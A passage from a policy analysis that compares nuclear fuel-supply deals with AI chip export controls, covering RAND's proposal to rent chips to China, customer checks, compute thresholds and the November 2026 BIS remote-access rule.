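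The Emirates could look to the United States for protection. American forces use Al Dhafra air base, and the United States proposed more than $19 billion in arms sales to the Emirates in 2007 and 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service. That relationship gives the Emirates less need for a weapons option and more to lose by breaking Article 7. It also gives their supplier reasons beyond the nuclear contract not to cut them off. Iran had no comparable protector, and its main adversary, the United States, was a party to most of the fuel offers.

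Comparing the Emirates with Iran cannot separate these explanations, because the two countries differ on almost all of them. Saudi Arabia's case helps a little. The kingdom has close security ties with the United States, has never lost a supply of nuclear fuel and has no reactors yet, and buying fuel would be cheaper for it too. Yet it refused for more than a decade to renounce enrichment, and its crown prince has said that it would seek a bomb if Iran built one. American protection and a reliable market were evidently not enough to make Saudi Arabia follow the Emirates, which suggests that the weapons option or prestige mattered more there.

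The timing of the offers also differed. The Emirates had no reactor or centrifuges when they signed, so they gave up only an option they had already decided against. Negotiators asked Iran to close its enrichment plant at Natanz, which employed its scientists and had become the centre of a national quarrel with the West. No government has tested whether the Emirates would have accepted the same terms if they already had an enrichment plant, or whether Iran would have accepted them before building one.

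## The proposal to rent chips to China instead of selling them

In August 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, would pay the US government 15% of its revenue from selling its H20 chip in China. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with earlier export limits, but the administration had blocked its sale that April. In the week of the announcement, the AI policy researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed in RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025) that American cloud companies instead buy the chips, keep them and rent their computing power to Chinese customers.

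Such rentals were already legal, even from data centres inside the United States, according to *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, had long advised that a company providing computing capacity ships nothing to the user and so exports nothing. Egan and Heim added the idea that rental should replace sales, with conditions attached.

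### What a supplier gains by keeping the chips

RAND lists several advantages of renting out chips instead of selling them. The chip designer and the cloud company both earn money, and the cloud company can check its customers and stop the service if relations worsen. Each renewal also gives the United States a chance to bargain, whereas a customer who owns chips needs to replace them only every three or four years.

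The proposal grew out of earlier work on customer checks. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) recommended that the US government make large compute providers verify who their customers are. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on Chinese cloud access because American companies would lose business while China built its own capacity or rented elsewhere. They were not worried about a Chinese company having a few advanced chips, but exported chips could be combined into one large system without the United States knowing. A provider renting out chips would see a customer accumulating computing power as it happened. They recommended requiring a licence for large rentals to companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations subject to special export restrictions.

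In December 2025, AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* extended the case for renting chips to countries other than China. Governments that want to choose their own AI models could rent chips in the United States or closely allied countries, on terms that depend on their purposes and their alignment with American safety and security standards. Governments that dislike relying on foreign data centres could have American companies build and run local ones. The article differs from Egan and Heim on China, listing the power to exclude Chinese customers altogether as an advantage of renting. It also warns that large sales without conditions would undermine either arrangement. Customers who can buy chips outright have little reason to accept restrictions on how they use them.

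### Checking who the customer is

Egan and Heim based their customer checks on those used in banking. A customer seeking a large amount of computing power would provide proof of incorporation, a registered address and the names of its directors. It would also give the name, date of birth, nationality, home address and identity number of everyone who owns at least 25% of it or exercises substantial control over it. The provider would check these details against government registries, ask what the computing power is for and investigate anyone the customer sublets it to.

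The provider then knows that the documents are consistent with public records. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of how compute providers could help regulators, notes that customers can falsify much of the routine account data, such as names, addresses and device identifiers. It still considers identity checks feasible, because few customers rent enough compute to train an advanced model, so a provider can investigate each one. Banks sometimes commission intelligence reports on the owners of risky clients, and a cloud company could do the same. Contracts of this size also go through a sales team, so the customer has to deal with the provider's staff and can't just fill in a web form.

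If the United States openly permitted rentals to China, disguised customers would be less of a problem, because Alibaba or Tencent could rent without a shell company. But a provider that knows who signed the contract may still not know whether a civilian customer is training a model for the Chinese military. Ownership records wouldn't show this if the military owns no share of the company, and the customer could lie about its purpose.

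Providers also have a financial reason not to look too closely at their best customers. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties under a 1970s law until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Egan and Heim conclude from this that a compute scheme needs substantial fines from the start.

### Counting chip-hours and limiting clusters

From its hourly bills, a cloud company can calculate the most computing a customer could have done. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, and each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second:

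10,000 × 7.8 million × 10¹⁵ = 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations

This figure is an upper limit because chips rarely work at full speed. At 40% of full speed, the customer would have performed about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations. Developers also experiment before the final training run, and Egan and Heim estimate that their total use could be two to four times what the final run needs. In this example, the finished model may have taken only a tenth to a fifth of the computing calculated from the bill. A provider relying on its bills would therefore overestimate the computing used for a training run on its own machines, which is safer than underestimating it.

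Egan and Heim would set a threshold at roughly the amount of computing used for the leading models of 2023 and adjust it over time. The provider would receive warnings when a customer reached 50% and 80% of the threshold, and would cut off any customer who reached the full threshold without passing the identity checks. They expected few borderline cases because most customers use either far less than the threshold or far more.

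The count is nearly certain for one provider's machines, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that billing records miss chips the customer owns or rents from competitors. A customer could split its work among several providers, much as bank clients break up deposits to stay below a reporting limit. Providers could catch this by comparing customer lists, although American competition law may restrict this. Egan and Heim suggest a cryptographic method that reveals only the names that appear on both lists.

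A provider could also limit how many chips it connects for one customer. Training an advanced model normally requires thousands of chips joined by a very fast network. The provider built that network, so it knows how many chips are in each cluster. Tan judges that 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, are enough to adjust an existing frontier model but far too few to train a new one.

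A customer with a small cluster can partly compensate by running it for longer. The rental in the example came to 900,000 chip-days, which a cluster of 2,000 chips would match in 450 days. Competitors would probably have advanced by then, but the customer would have its model. Tan warns that a customer can also spread one training run over several sites. A limit on cluster size therefore needs to be combined with a limit on total chip-hours, and neither works well if another provider will supply the rest.

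### Inferring what the chips are doing

Cloud companies promise not to read their customers' code or data, but they can observe the machines from outside, and training has a recognisable pattern. *Governing Through the Cloud* predicted that a frontier training run in 2024 would use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular communication among them and little internet traffic.

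In laboratory tests, software has recognised such patterns well. The study cites classifiers that distinguished AI jobs across ten model designs with 95% accuracy, using a dataset of more than 3,000 jobs. More recently, Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured only the power drawn by a single Nvidia H200, recording 930 five-second traces from seventeen language models and twenty-five programs unrelated to AI. Software trained on these traces separated training, inference (running a finished model) and other computing with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen before. The step in which training updates the model's weights was especially easy to recognise.

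Even with fairly accurate software, most of a provider's alarms could be false if forbidden training runs are rare. Suppose it checks 1,000 large jobs, of which 10 are forbidden runs, and its software is wrong 5% of the time in either direction. It would catch nine or ten of the runs and wrongly flag about 50 legitimate jobs, so about five out of six alarms would be false. Commercial data centres also run a wider range of machines and software than the experiments covered, so accuracy there may be lower. The provider would therefore have to treat an alarm as a reason to ask the customer questions rather than as proof of a violation.

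A customer can alter its program to hide what it is doing. Gargiulo tried four ways of making training look like inference and recorded another 680 traces, but presents them as a starting point for stronger tests. *Governing Through the Cloud* expects such disguises to slow the customer's work, which would make cheating harder but still possible.

For now, a provider can be fairly confident that a large customer is training a model, but has little idea what the model is for. Even a perfect classifier couldn't identify the purpose, because a model for customer service and a model for military planning can produce the same power trace. The provider can't currently verify the code or the training data without seeing them, and some cloud companies sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to look. The same technology might eventually let a customer prove a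 specific fact, such as which dataset it used, without revealing the rest.

### Stopping the service without recovering the model

Suspension is the most dependable of these controls. The provider holds the machines, so it can close an account, reduce the number of chips or slow the work pending an investigation. Cloud companies already suspend accounts routinely. According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, however, they can't yet block a particular model while leaving a customer's other work alone, because they would have to see the code to tell them apart.

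A customer whose access is cut off keeps whatever it has already downloaded. A model with a trillion weights stored at two bytes each occupies two terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in under half an hour. Developers also save copies during training, so a customer cut off halfway through a run can continue on other chips from the latest copy.

A trained model is harder to control than spent fuel once a customer has downloaded it. Russia could still collect the fuel at Bushehr, where inspectors can count it, and Iran couldn't extract the plutonium without a reprocessing plant. A downloaded model is ready to use, and inspectors can't confirm that every copy has been deleted.

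A former customer still needs chips to run the model. If its own chips are scarce or slow, it can serve fewer users. That would hurt a company with a hundred million users but make little difference to a military or intelligence unit that needs the model for a few analysts.

The controls on training therefore have to work before the weights leave the data centre. A provider could avoid the problem by renting chips only for running models, or by offering American models whose weights stay with the developer, as AI Frontiers suggests. If the provider then suspended access, the customer would keep only the answers it had already received, though those have some value too. The US government has accused Chinese developers of collecting the outputs of American models in bulk to train competitors at lower cost, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump says China is blocking Nvidia H200 purchases despite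 US approval*.

### What one chip earns

RAND says that renting brings in more money than selling because it creates two revenue streams instead of one. An example with illustrative round numbers shows when that is true. Suppose a chip costs $30,000 and rents for $2.50 an hour. Four years is 35,040 hours, and at 80% use the cloud company can bill for 28,032 of them. Suppose also that the chip's share of the server, network, building, electricity and staff costs $0.75 an hour, whether or not the chip is rented.

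| Over four years | Amount |
|---|---|
| Rental income | $70,080 |
| Purchase of the chip | −$30,000 |
| Operating and other equipment costs | −$26,280 |
| Left for the cloud company | $13,800 |

Nvidia receives $30,000 whether the buyer is Chinese or American. Renting adds $13,800 for the cloud company, and much of the $26,280 also goes to American suppliers and workers. The US government does worse unless it taxes the rental, because a 15% share of a direct sale to China would have brought it $4,500.

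The profit is sensitive to the assumptions. The cloud company breaks even by charging about $2.01 an hour. If customers use the chip 60% of the time, it loses $3,720. The company also pays for the chip upfront but earns the income over four years, so if it wants a 10% annual return, the profit is worth only about $4,700 today.

One reported contract suggests the rental price is plausible. Tan writes that Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, or $80,000 per chip. He does not give the contract's length, but for round-the-clock access the price per chip would be about $3.04 an hour over three years or $1.83 over five, for a faster chip than the H200.

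The comparison also assumes that a Chinese customer adds to demand. If chips are scarce and an American company would pay the same rent, renting to China earns the United States nothing extra. AI Frontiers reports that American AI companies have faced chip shortages. During a shortage, the better argument for renting is that the owner keeps control of the chips.

### The case for selling

The Trump administration's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 calls for exporting the "full AI technology stack", from chips to models and applications, so that other countries don't adopt a rival's. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, warned that China would otherwise win over developing countries with Huawei chips and DeepSeek models. The technology adviser Michael Kratsios pointed to mobile networks, where Huawei sold complete packages that American companies couldn't match.

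In China's case, the argument for selling is that customers who use Nvidia's chips also build their programs on Nvidia's software and then find it hard to switch. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) adds that a ban pushes China to develop its own chips more effectively. This is also a serious objection to renting, because many Chinese organisations will want machines in China even if they can rent them abroad. If Nvidia is not allowed to supply those machines, Huawei gets the orders and the experience.

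The claim about dependence is weaker. Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* compares a chip to a generator, whose maker can't control what the owner powers with it or stop the owner from switching brands. Google and Anthropic both moved much of their work away from Nvidia's chips without any political pressure. Chip sales also don't bring customers to American models. AI Frontiers counts 103 Chinese models for 2024, of which 100 were trained on American hardware. The comparison with mobile networks also fails, because a country that buys Huawei's network equipment must use Huawei's software, while an AI chip runs any model.

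The administration nevertheless went further in December 2025 and agreed to sales of the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. Under a January 2026 BIS rule, officials review each application individually instead of presuming denial. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Exports must not reduce supply to American customers, shipments to China may not exceed half the number sold in the United States, Chinese buyers must screen their own customers, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips. The government also collects 25%. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

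The rule imposes conditions before delivery, while the United States still has the chip. After delivery, it relies on the buyer's promises, a weakness that renting would remove.

China then declined much of what the United States had agreed to sell. By May 2026 the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but none had received any, according to Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). Trump said that Beijing "chose not to" approve the purchases because it wanted to develop its own chips. Some deliveries followed, and Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of sales to China from the H200's product family in the quarter to October. In November Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped these shipments. About 600,000 H200s were then waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland.

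Beijing's reluctance to buy chips is evidence against the theory that sales create dependence, because a government that fears dependence can refuse to buy. But it doesn't show that a ban would have worked better, since earlier American bans may be why Chinese officials wanted domestic chips so badly.

*The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) proposes allowing limited sales. The United States had a lead of roughly 10 to 1 in total stocks of AI chips, weighted by performance, and the proposal would let sales reduce it to 8 or 9 to 1. If the American stock is 100 units and the Chinese stock is 10, a ratio of 8 to 1 would allow China 12.5 units, a quarter more than before. The proposal would also limit sales to chips that match what Chinese companies can already make in quantity. The H200 does not qualify because it has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's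 best chip at the time.

John Moolenaar, who chairs a House committee on China, proposed a stricter version that would stop sales whenever the ratio fell below 10 to 1. Either version needs a reliable count of Chinese chips, but none exists. For 2025, the administration estimated Huawei's output at 200,000 AI chips, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put it at about 800,000.

A limit on chip stocks would also not cover rented chips. If a Chinese developer rented a chip in Virginia, it would count towards the American total even while it trained a Chinese model. A government that combined capped sales with rental would need to count chips by user as well as by location.

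The other main objection, as Tan summarises it, comes from people who want to restrict both sales and rental because it makes no sense to withhold a chip and then supply its computing power. Rented chips can help Chinese companies match American models sooner and take customers from American companies, and the same models may have military uses. Egan and Heim's answer is to allow small rentals and scrutinise large ones. But Chinese developers most want the large rentals, which are also the most profitable. Whoever sets the threshold must therefore choose between giving up much of the revenue and influence that the proposal was meant to bring the United States and helping a rival train its best models.

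### Why a Chinese customer might refuse

A company that trains a model on rented chips must send its data and code to machines it doesn't control. American cloud companies generally say they don't monitor their customers' work, but they have the technical means to do so. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act also lets the US government collect information from American providers about foreigners abroad. Some in Washington see this as a reason to welcome Chinese customers. Tan thinks that Chinese companies prefer, for the same reason, to rent in third countries, where American agencies have less legal and practical reach.

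The benefits that the United States expects from renting therefore conflict. Closer monitoring provides better intelligence and better control over misuse, but it drives away the customers worth monitoring. A company with an important model would be among the first to leave because it has the most to lose from exposure.

Beijing reportedly worries that even H200s bought by Chinese companies contain hidden vulnerabilities, because the chips pass through American territory before delivery (Engadget, *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*), so it is unlikely to prefer renting chips in a data centre in the United States. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* reports that officials have also told Chinese AI laboratories to use domestic chips for running models while the government considers access to H200s for advanced research.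 If officials apply the same policy to rented chips, Chinese customers will rent mostly for training, which leaves them with a model that nobody can take back.

Customers also fear being cut off. An American cloud contract would depend on politics, as India's fuel supply for the Tarapur reactors did, and the customer would have even less warning of a cutoff. The "continuous leverage" that RAND promotes to Washington would look to Beijing like a permanent risk of losing access to compute.

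Longer contracts would reassure the customer but reduce the supplier's leverage. Tan reports that Chinese companies have reserved computing power in Southeast Asia for five to seven years. A customer with such a contract negotiates less often than one who buys new chips every three or four years, so renewals would give the United States less leverage than sales do. The United States would be left with the threat to stop the service before the contract ends. Tan argues that it can use this threat effectively only once, since China would respond by speeding up its own chip production. China might also retaliate, as it did in 2025 when it restricted exports of rare earths, metals that American industry needs.

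### Whether chips can be controlled like uranium

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the comparison between AI and nuclear technology. It argues mainly from excludability, the degree to which holders of a resource can keep it from others. A nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are rare enough for a group of suppliers to control. AI has no such ingredient, because smugglers move chips across borders, competitors will learn to make them, better algorithms reduce the number required, and anyone can copy a trained model.

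The article makes nuclear material sound easier to control than it has been. Iran built thousands of centrifuges even though established suppliers refused to sell it an enrichment plant. Nuclear controls have slowed countries down and made their efforts visible, and chip controls can't be expected to do more. AI Frontiers likewise describes export controls as a way to gain time.

Its point about smuggling supports renting. Smugglers reportedly brought tens to hundreds of thousands of American chips into China in 2024, and they can't resell a chip that never leaves an American data centre.

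Competition from Chinese chips is a problem for renting as much as for selling. China can't yet meet its own demand, and Huawei's published plans include no chip to match the H200 before late 2027. Once Chinese companies can get enough good chips at home, an American threat to end a rental will lose most of its force. Better algorithms also weaken control over rentals, because a compute threshold that covers every frontier model one year may miss some the next. Egan and Heim proposed regular reviews of the threshold to address this, but a review can only lower it for future rentals.

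The most damaging part of the criticism is that customers can copy the models they train on rented chips. Keeping ownership of the chips does not prevent this, and it defeats the main promise of renting, which is that the supplier can withdraw access later. The objection applies to rentals for training and is much weaker when the customer only runs a model whose weights the supplier holds.

AI Frontiers also argues that a single old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes more useful gradually. Nuclear inspectors can organise their work around the amount of highly enriched uranium needed for one bomb. No comparable amount of computing marks the point at which a model becomes dangerous, so any limit on rentals will be a matter of judgement, and a customer just below the limit may be nearly as capable as one just above it.

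## Chinese firms' rented chips in third countries and the US rule of November 2026

When Egan and Heim proposed in August 2025 that American companies rent chips to China, Chinese companies were already renting them from data centres in other countries. No government had negotiated these rentals or set conditions for them. American officials tolerated the practice until November 2026, when BIS began requiring a licence for large rentals outside the United States.

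### How Chinese companies rented abroad

The known cases differ greatly in size. INF Tech, a Shanghai AI company, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Tencent's $1.2 billion contract with a Japanese provider gives it access to 15,000 B200s, which are also Blackwell chips. Alibaba and ByteDance, which created TikTok, have trained models in Southeast Asian data centres.

Import figures suggest that renting chips to Chinese firms in third countries became a large business. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly ranked among the ten biggest importers of advanced American AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), which links their rise to Chinese demand for rented computing. Smugglers probably moved some of these chips on to China, so the figures don't show how many stayed for rental.

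Chinese companies rented advanced chips because they could not freely buy them. Since November 2023, a supplier has needed a licence to ship such chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever that company operates. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this still applied to foreign subsidiaries, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A supplier therefore needed a licence to ship the chips to ByteDance's own data centre in Malaysia, but a Malaysian company could buy the same chips without one being required and rent them to ByteDance.

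Renting the chips seemed to need no licence because BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing capacity was outside its export rules. In May 2025 it warned that supplying chips to a cloud provider that trains models for Chinese companies could be a sign of a link to weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. A foreign company that trained a model useful for those purposes risked being added to the Entity List. The warning concerned military uses, so renting chips for commercial training still appeared lawful.

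Leaving the practice alone had three benefits for the United States, though each is smaller than it would be for chips on US soil. Nvidia still sold the chips, but the profit from renting them out goes to a foreign firm. A data-centre operator in Malaysia or Japan could know who was using them, but it has no general duty to tell the US government. Washington could also threaten to end the rentals if relations with China worsened, but Tan had argued that it could use the threat effectively only once.

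### What the rule requires

BIS released the rule on 16 November 2026 and published it three days later. It took effect at once, but the public can comment until 19 January 2027. According to BIS's announcement (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, takes that unusual statement as evidence of disagreement within the government over whether to issue the rule at all.

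The main provision, a new section 744.24 of the export regulations, requires a licence to send advanced AI chips or servers to a foreign data centre if the sender knows that the site provides, or will provide, Chinese companies with computing power above 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the US measure of a chip's power, and the limit applies to the total for all the chips involved. The same limit applies to companies from Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo, a list of 22 that also includes Russia, Iran and North Korea.

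A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. The location of the company's users doesn't matter, so a provider needs to be as careful with a Chinese company serving customers in Brazil as with one serving customers in Shanghai. BIS will decide license applications case by case, and none of the usual license exceptions applies.

**Linked data centres.** An operator can't escape the limit by dividing a customer's work among several of its buildings, because the rule adds up the capacity of sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), the text does not settle whether an operator must combine the capacity it provides to separate Chinese customers. If five unrelated Chinese companies each rent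 200 H100 chips at one site, each has about 3.2 million TPP, well below the limit, but together they have 15.8 million. It is also uncertain what happens when one customer rents just under the limit from several unconnected providers. Spreading a single training run over those sites may create the link that brings them under the rule.

The limit also covers indirect access through intermediaries. A Singaporean company with no Chinese owner would count if it rented chips to train a model for a Chinese company or to help with the training. Providing a model to a Chinese company is also enough, which makes the rule very broad. A European developer might rent chips in Malaysia and sell access to its model to thousands of customers worldwide, including one Chinese company, and it would be hard to say how much of its computing was for that customer.

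**Ownership checks.** A chip seller must find out how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls them. This is meant to catch Chinese companies that reorganise or spin off a subsidiary to avoid the rule. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the law presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use until the seller resolves the doubt. This gives the seller a strong reason to ask, which Egan and Heim thought providers would otherwise lack. The seller still depends on the data centre's records, and a customer that lies about its ownership can deceive both.

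An operator that installs chips for local customers and later rents too many of them to a Chinese company needs a licence at that point, even if it took no part in importing them. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that a seller shipping chips without a licence must warn the recipient of this requirement, so operators will find it difficult to claim they did not know about it.

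The United States claims authority over a Malaysian company running a data centre in Malaysia because the chips remain subject to American export rules wherever they go, not because of the company's location or nationality. This applies even when the chips are in foreign-made servers, because the rule removes the usual allowance for small amounts of American content.

Operators that already provide a "significant volume" of computing to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer puts the deadline at 17 February 2027 and says operators must hold the licence by then, not just have applied for it. An operator that continues without one faces "future export restrictions". The rule does not define a significant volume, though BIS probably means the 12 million threshold. Chinese companies have reserved capacity in Southeast Asia for terms of five to seven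 years, so a refusal could end a contract with most of its term left.

**Recommendation systems.** The licence requirement does not apply to computing used only to rank, filter or suggest products and content, as online shops and social networks do, provided the exporter reports the arrangement. Alibaba and ByteDance run large businesses of this kind. The exemption excludes systems that generate new content, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026). But the same chips can run both kinds of system, and an operator would need the customer's cooperation to check whether a model recommends videos or writes computer code.

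### How much computing the threshold allows

TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

989.5 × 16 = 15,832 TPP

An H100 has 15,832 TPP, so a customer with 758 of them is over the 12 million limit. A B200 has 36,000 TPP, so 334 are enough. Nvidia sells B200s in racks of 72, and it takes five racks to exceed the limit.

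To find how much training a cluster at the threshold could do, divide by 16 again to get the operations per second, then multiply by the 31.5 million seconds in a year. At 40% of full speed, as in the earlier example, this gives:

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second

7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 31.5 million × 0.4 ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations a year

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A customer just below the American limit would need a little over a year to reach that figure. Training with 8-bit numbers would roughly halve the time, because the chips perform about twice as many operations for the same TPP.

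The two rentals with known chip counts were far above the threshold:

| Cluster | Total TPP | Multiple of the threshold | Operations a year at 40% use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 758 H100s | 12 million | 1 | 9.5 × 10²⁴ |
| INF Tech, 2,300 Blackwell chips | 83 million | 7 | 6.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Tencent, 15,000 B200s | 540 million | 45 | 4.3 × 10²⁶ |

The row for INF Tech assumes that its chips are as fast as the B200. Tan judged a cluster of that size far too small to train a new frontier model, and the rule's threshold is only a seventh of that size. BIS has therefore set the limit low enough to cover customers who adjust existing models or run them for many users, as well as those who train models from scratch. This fits the stated purpose, which includes running advanced models as well as training them. The limit leaves much less room for harmless commercial rentals than Egan and Heim intended when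 they proposed scrutinising only customers near the frontier.

The limit applies to capacity at any one time, not to cumulative use. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s for three years and perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations without reaching it, although its competitors could have trained the same model in a few weeks. A provider that counted chip-hours, as Egan and Heim suggested, would notice the cumulative use.

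### Chips inside the United States

The new section does not cover data centres in the United States, because it controls exports, shipments from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. A chip in Virginia has undergone none of these, as National Law Review explains, so an American cloud company may still rent Tencent as many chips there as the law otherwise allows. It needs a licence to rent Tencent the same capacity from a data centre in Singapore.

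BIS now requires a licence for any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because it considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Recipients with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the supplier reports to BIS every month.

| Location and operator | Shipping new chips there | Renting more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company |
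|---|---|---|
| United States, any operator | No export takes place | Outside the rule |
| Japan, any operator | No licence for the destination itself | Licence needed |
| Malaysia, American operator | Exempt, with monthly reports | Licence needed |
| Malaysia, other operator | Licence needed | Licence needed |

These differences give American companies an advantage in the five countries, since a local competitor must wait for a licence before installing any advanced chips. The advantage may not last, because President Trump has also talked about restricting data centres that American companies run abroad.

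The result resembles what RAND proposed, with Chinese customers free to rent in the United States and restricted elsewhere. BIS probably didn't design the rule as a rental policy, since it announced it as a way to stop companies from circumventing export controls through third countries. Rentals in the United States remain unrestricted because BIS's power over exports doesn't extend to chips that never leave the country. Not all the displaced customers will move to American data centres, where US intelligence agencies have more reach. They can choose small rentals abroad, large ones in the United States, a licence application that may fail, or Chinese chips.

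The rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to design their own advanced chips and have them made in foreign factories. Without that provision, a company that lost its rented capacity in Malaysia might have replaced it with such chips.

### What BIS repealed

The same document repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last week as BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). That rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, placed few restrictions on 18 favoured countries and limited how many chips most others could receive. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

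The old rule was looser in one respect, because it would have let a customer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. That is equivalent to about 1,700 H100s and is more than twice the new threshold. But the comparison is imperfect, because the old allowance applied to shipments to a single customer, while the new threshold applies to the computing power that Chinese companies can use.

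The Diffusion Rule would also have made the unpublished weights of certain advanced models subject to American export rules anywhere in the world. This provision was the closest equivalent in AI regulation to a nuclear supplier's rights over the plutonium that forms in its fuel.

With the repeal, the United States claims more control over who may use its chips but gives up its authority over the models trained on them. The loss is probably small in practice, because copies of model weights are hard to trace and a customer could have avoided the control altogether by publishing the weights.

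BIS kept the part of the export regulations that extends American authority to advanced chips made abroad with American technology, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The new controls depend on that provision because factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's advanced chips.

### Whether BIS had the authority

The legal dispute concerns both past and future rentals. BIS now claims that many past rentals were illegal all along. The 2023 rule required a licence for chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS argues that this always included chips bought on a Chinese company's behalf and chips in a data centre where a Chinese company used more than half the computing power. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS as saying that the requirement "is not, and has never been" limited to the companies that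 receive the hardware. BIS advises anyone who broke the rule under this reading to report themselves.

On this interpretation, INF Tech's rental would have needed a licence if the Indonesian site had fewer than 4,600 comparable chips in total. Tencent's rental would have needed one if its provider's site had fewer than 30,000. The provider might also have needed a licence if it bought the chips specifically for Tencent's contract.

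The wording can support this interpretation, at least in the last case. If a provider orders 15,000 chips because Tencent has promised to rent them all, it is reasonable to say that the chips are for Tencent. But BIS had told the industry for years that providing computing capacity was not an export. When it warned about training AI models for Chinese companies in May 2025, it referred to weapons and military intelligence and did not mention a 50% test. Morrison Foerster calls the claims about past deployments "contestable", and National Law Review objects that they apply retroactively. The companies have the stronger case, since they could hardly have deduced the 50% test from the words "for an entity".

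BIS has a stronger case for future shipments. Governments commonly restrict exports because of how the recipient will use them, and the rule does only that when a seller ships chips to a data centre. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule narrows the old advice without overturning it entirely.

Chips that are already installed are the hardest case. When an operator accepts a new Chinese customer, the chips stay in the same building under the same owner, but BIS treats the change from a permitted to a forbidden use as a transfer within the country, which needs a licence. If a court accepted this, BIS could regulate a foreign company's services by redefining them as movements of hardware. WilmerHale doubts that the existing statute supports every part of the rule, and notes that the rule doesn't identify which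 prohibition the licences for existing services would lift.

BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend the export-control statute to the use of controlled technology through cloud services. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, but it had not become law by mid-November, when the new rule appeared. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't finish passing it before the session ends in early January 2027. BIS's support for the bill weakens its claim that it already had the power to control such use, although an agency may reasonably want Congress to confirm a power that others dispute. The bill's sponsors described it as covering remote access in general, so it might also apply to data centres inside the United States.

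Lawyers have mainly advised the industry on how to comply. Morrison Foerster singles out the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as subjects for public comments, and several firms advise operators to renegotiate their contracts so that they can ask who their customers' customers are. Malaysia, one of the host states, is moving towards disclosure. Its trade minister said around the time of the rule that data centres would have to report their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Those reports could help reveal smuggling, but not who is renting the chips that remain in the data centres. A data centre that imports far more chips than its electricity use can explain has probably sent some elsewhere.

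### The host state compared with a fuel customer

Malaysia and Indonesia are now partly in the position of a country that imports reactor fuel. The equipment is on their territory and belongs to their companies, but the supplier's government still has a say in what those companies do with it. India owned the American fuel at Tarapur but needed American agreement to reprocess it.

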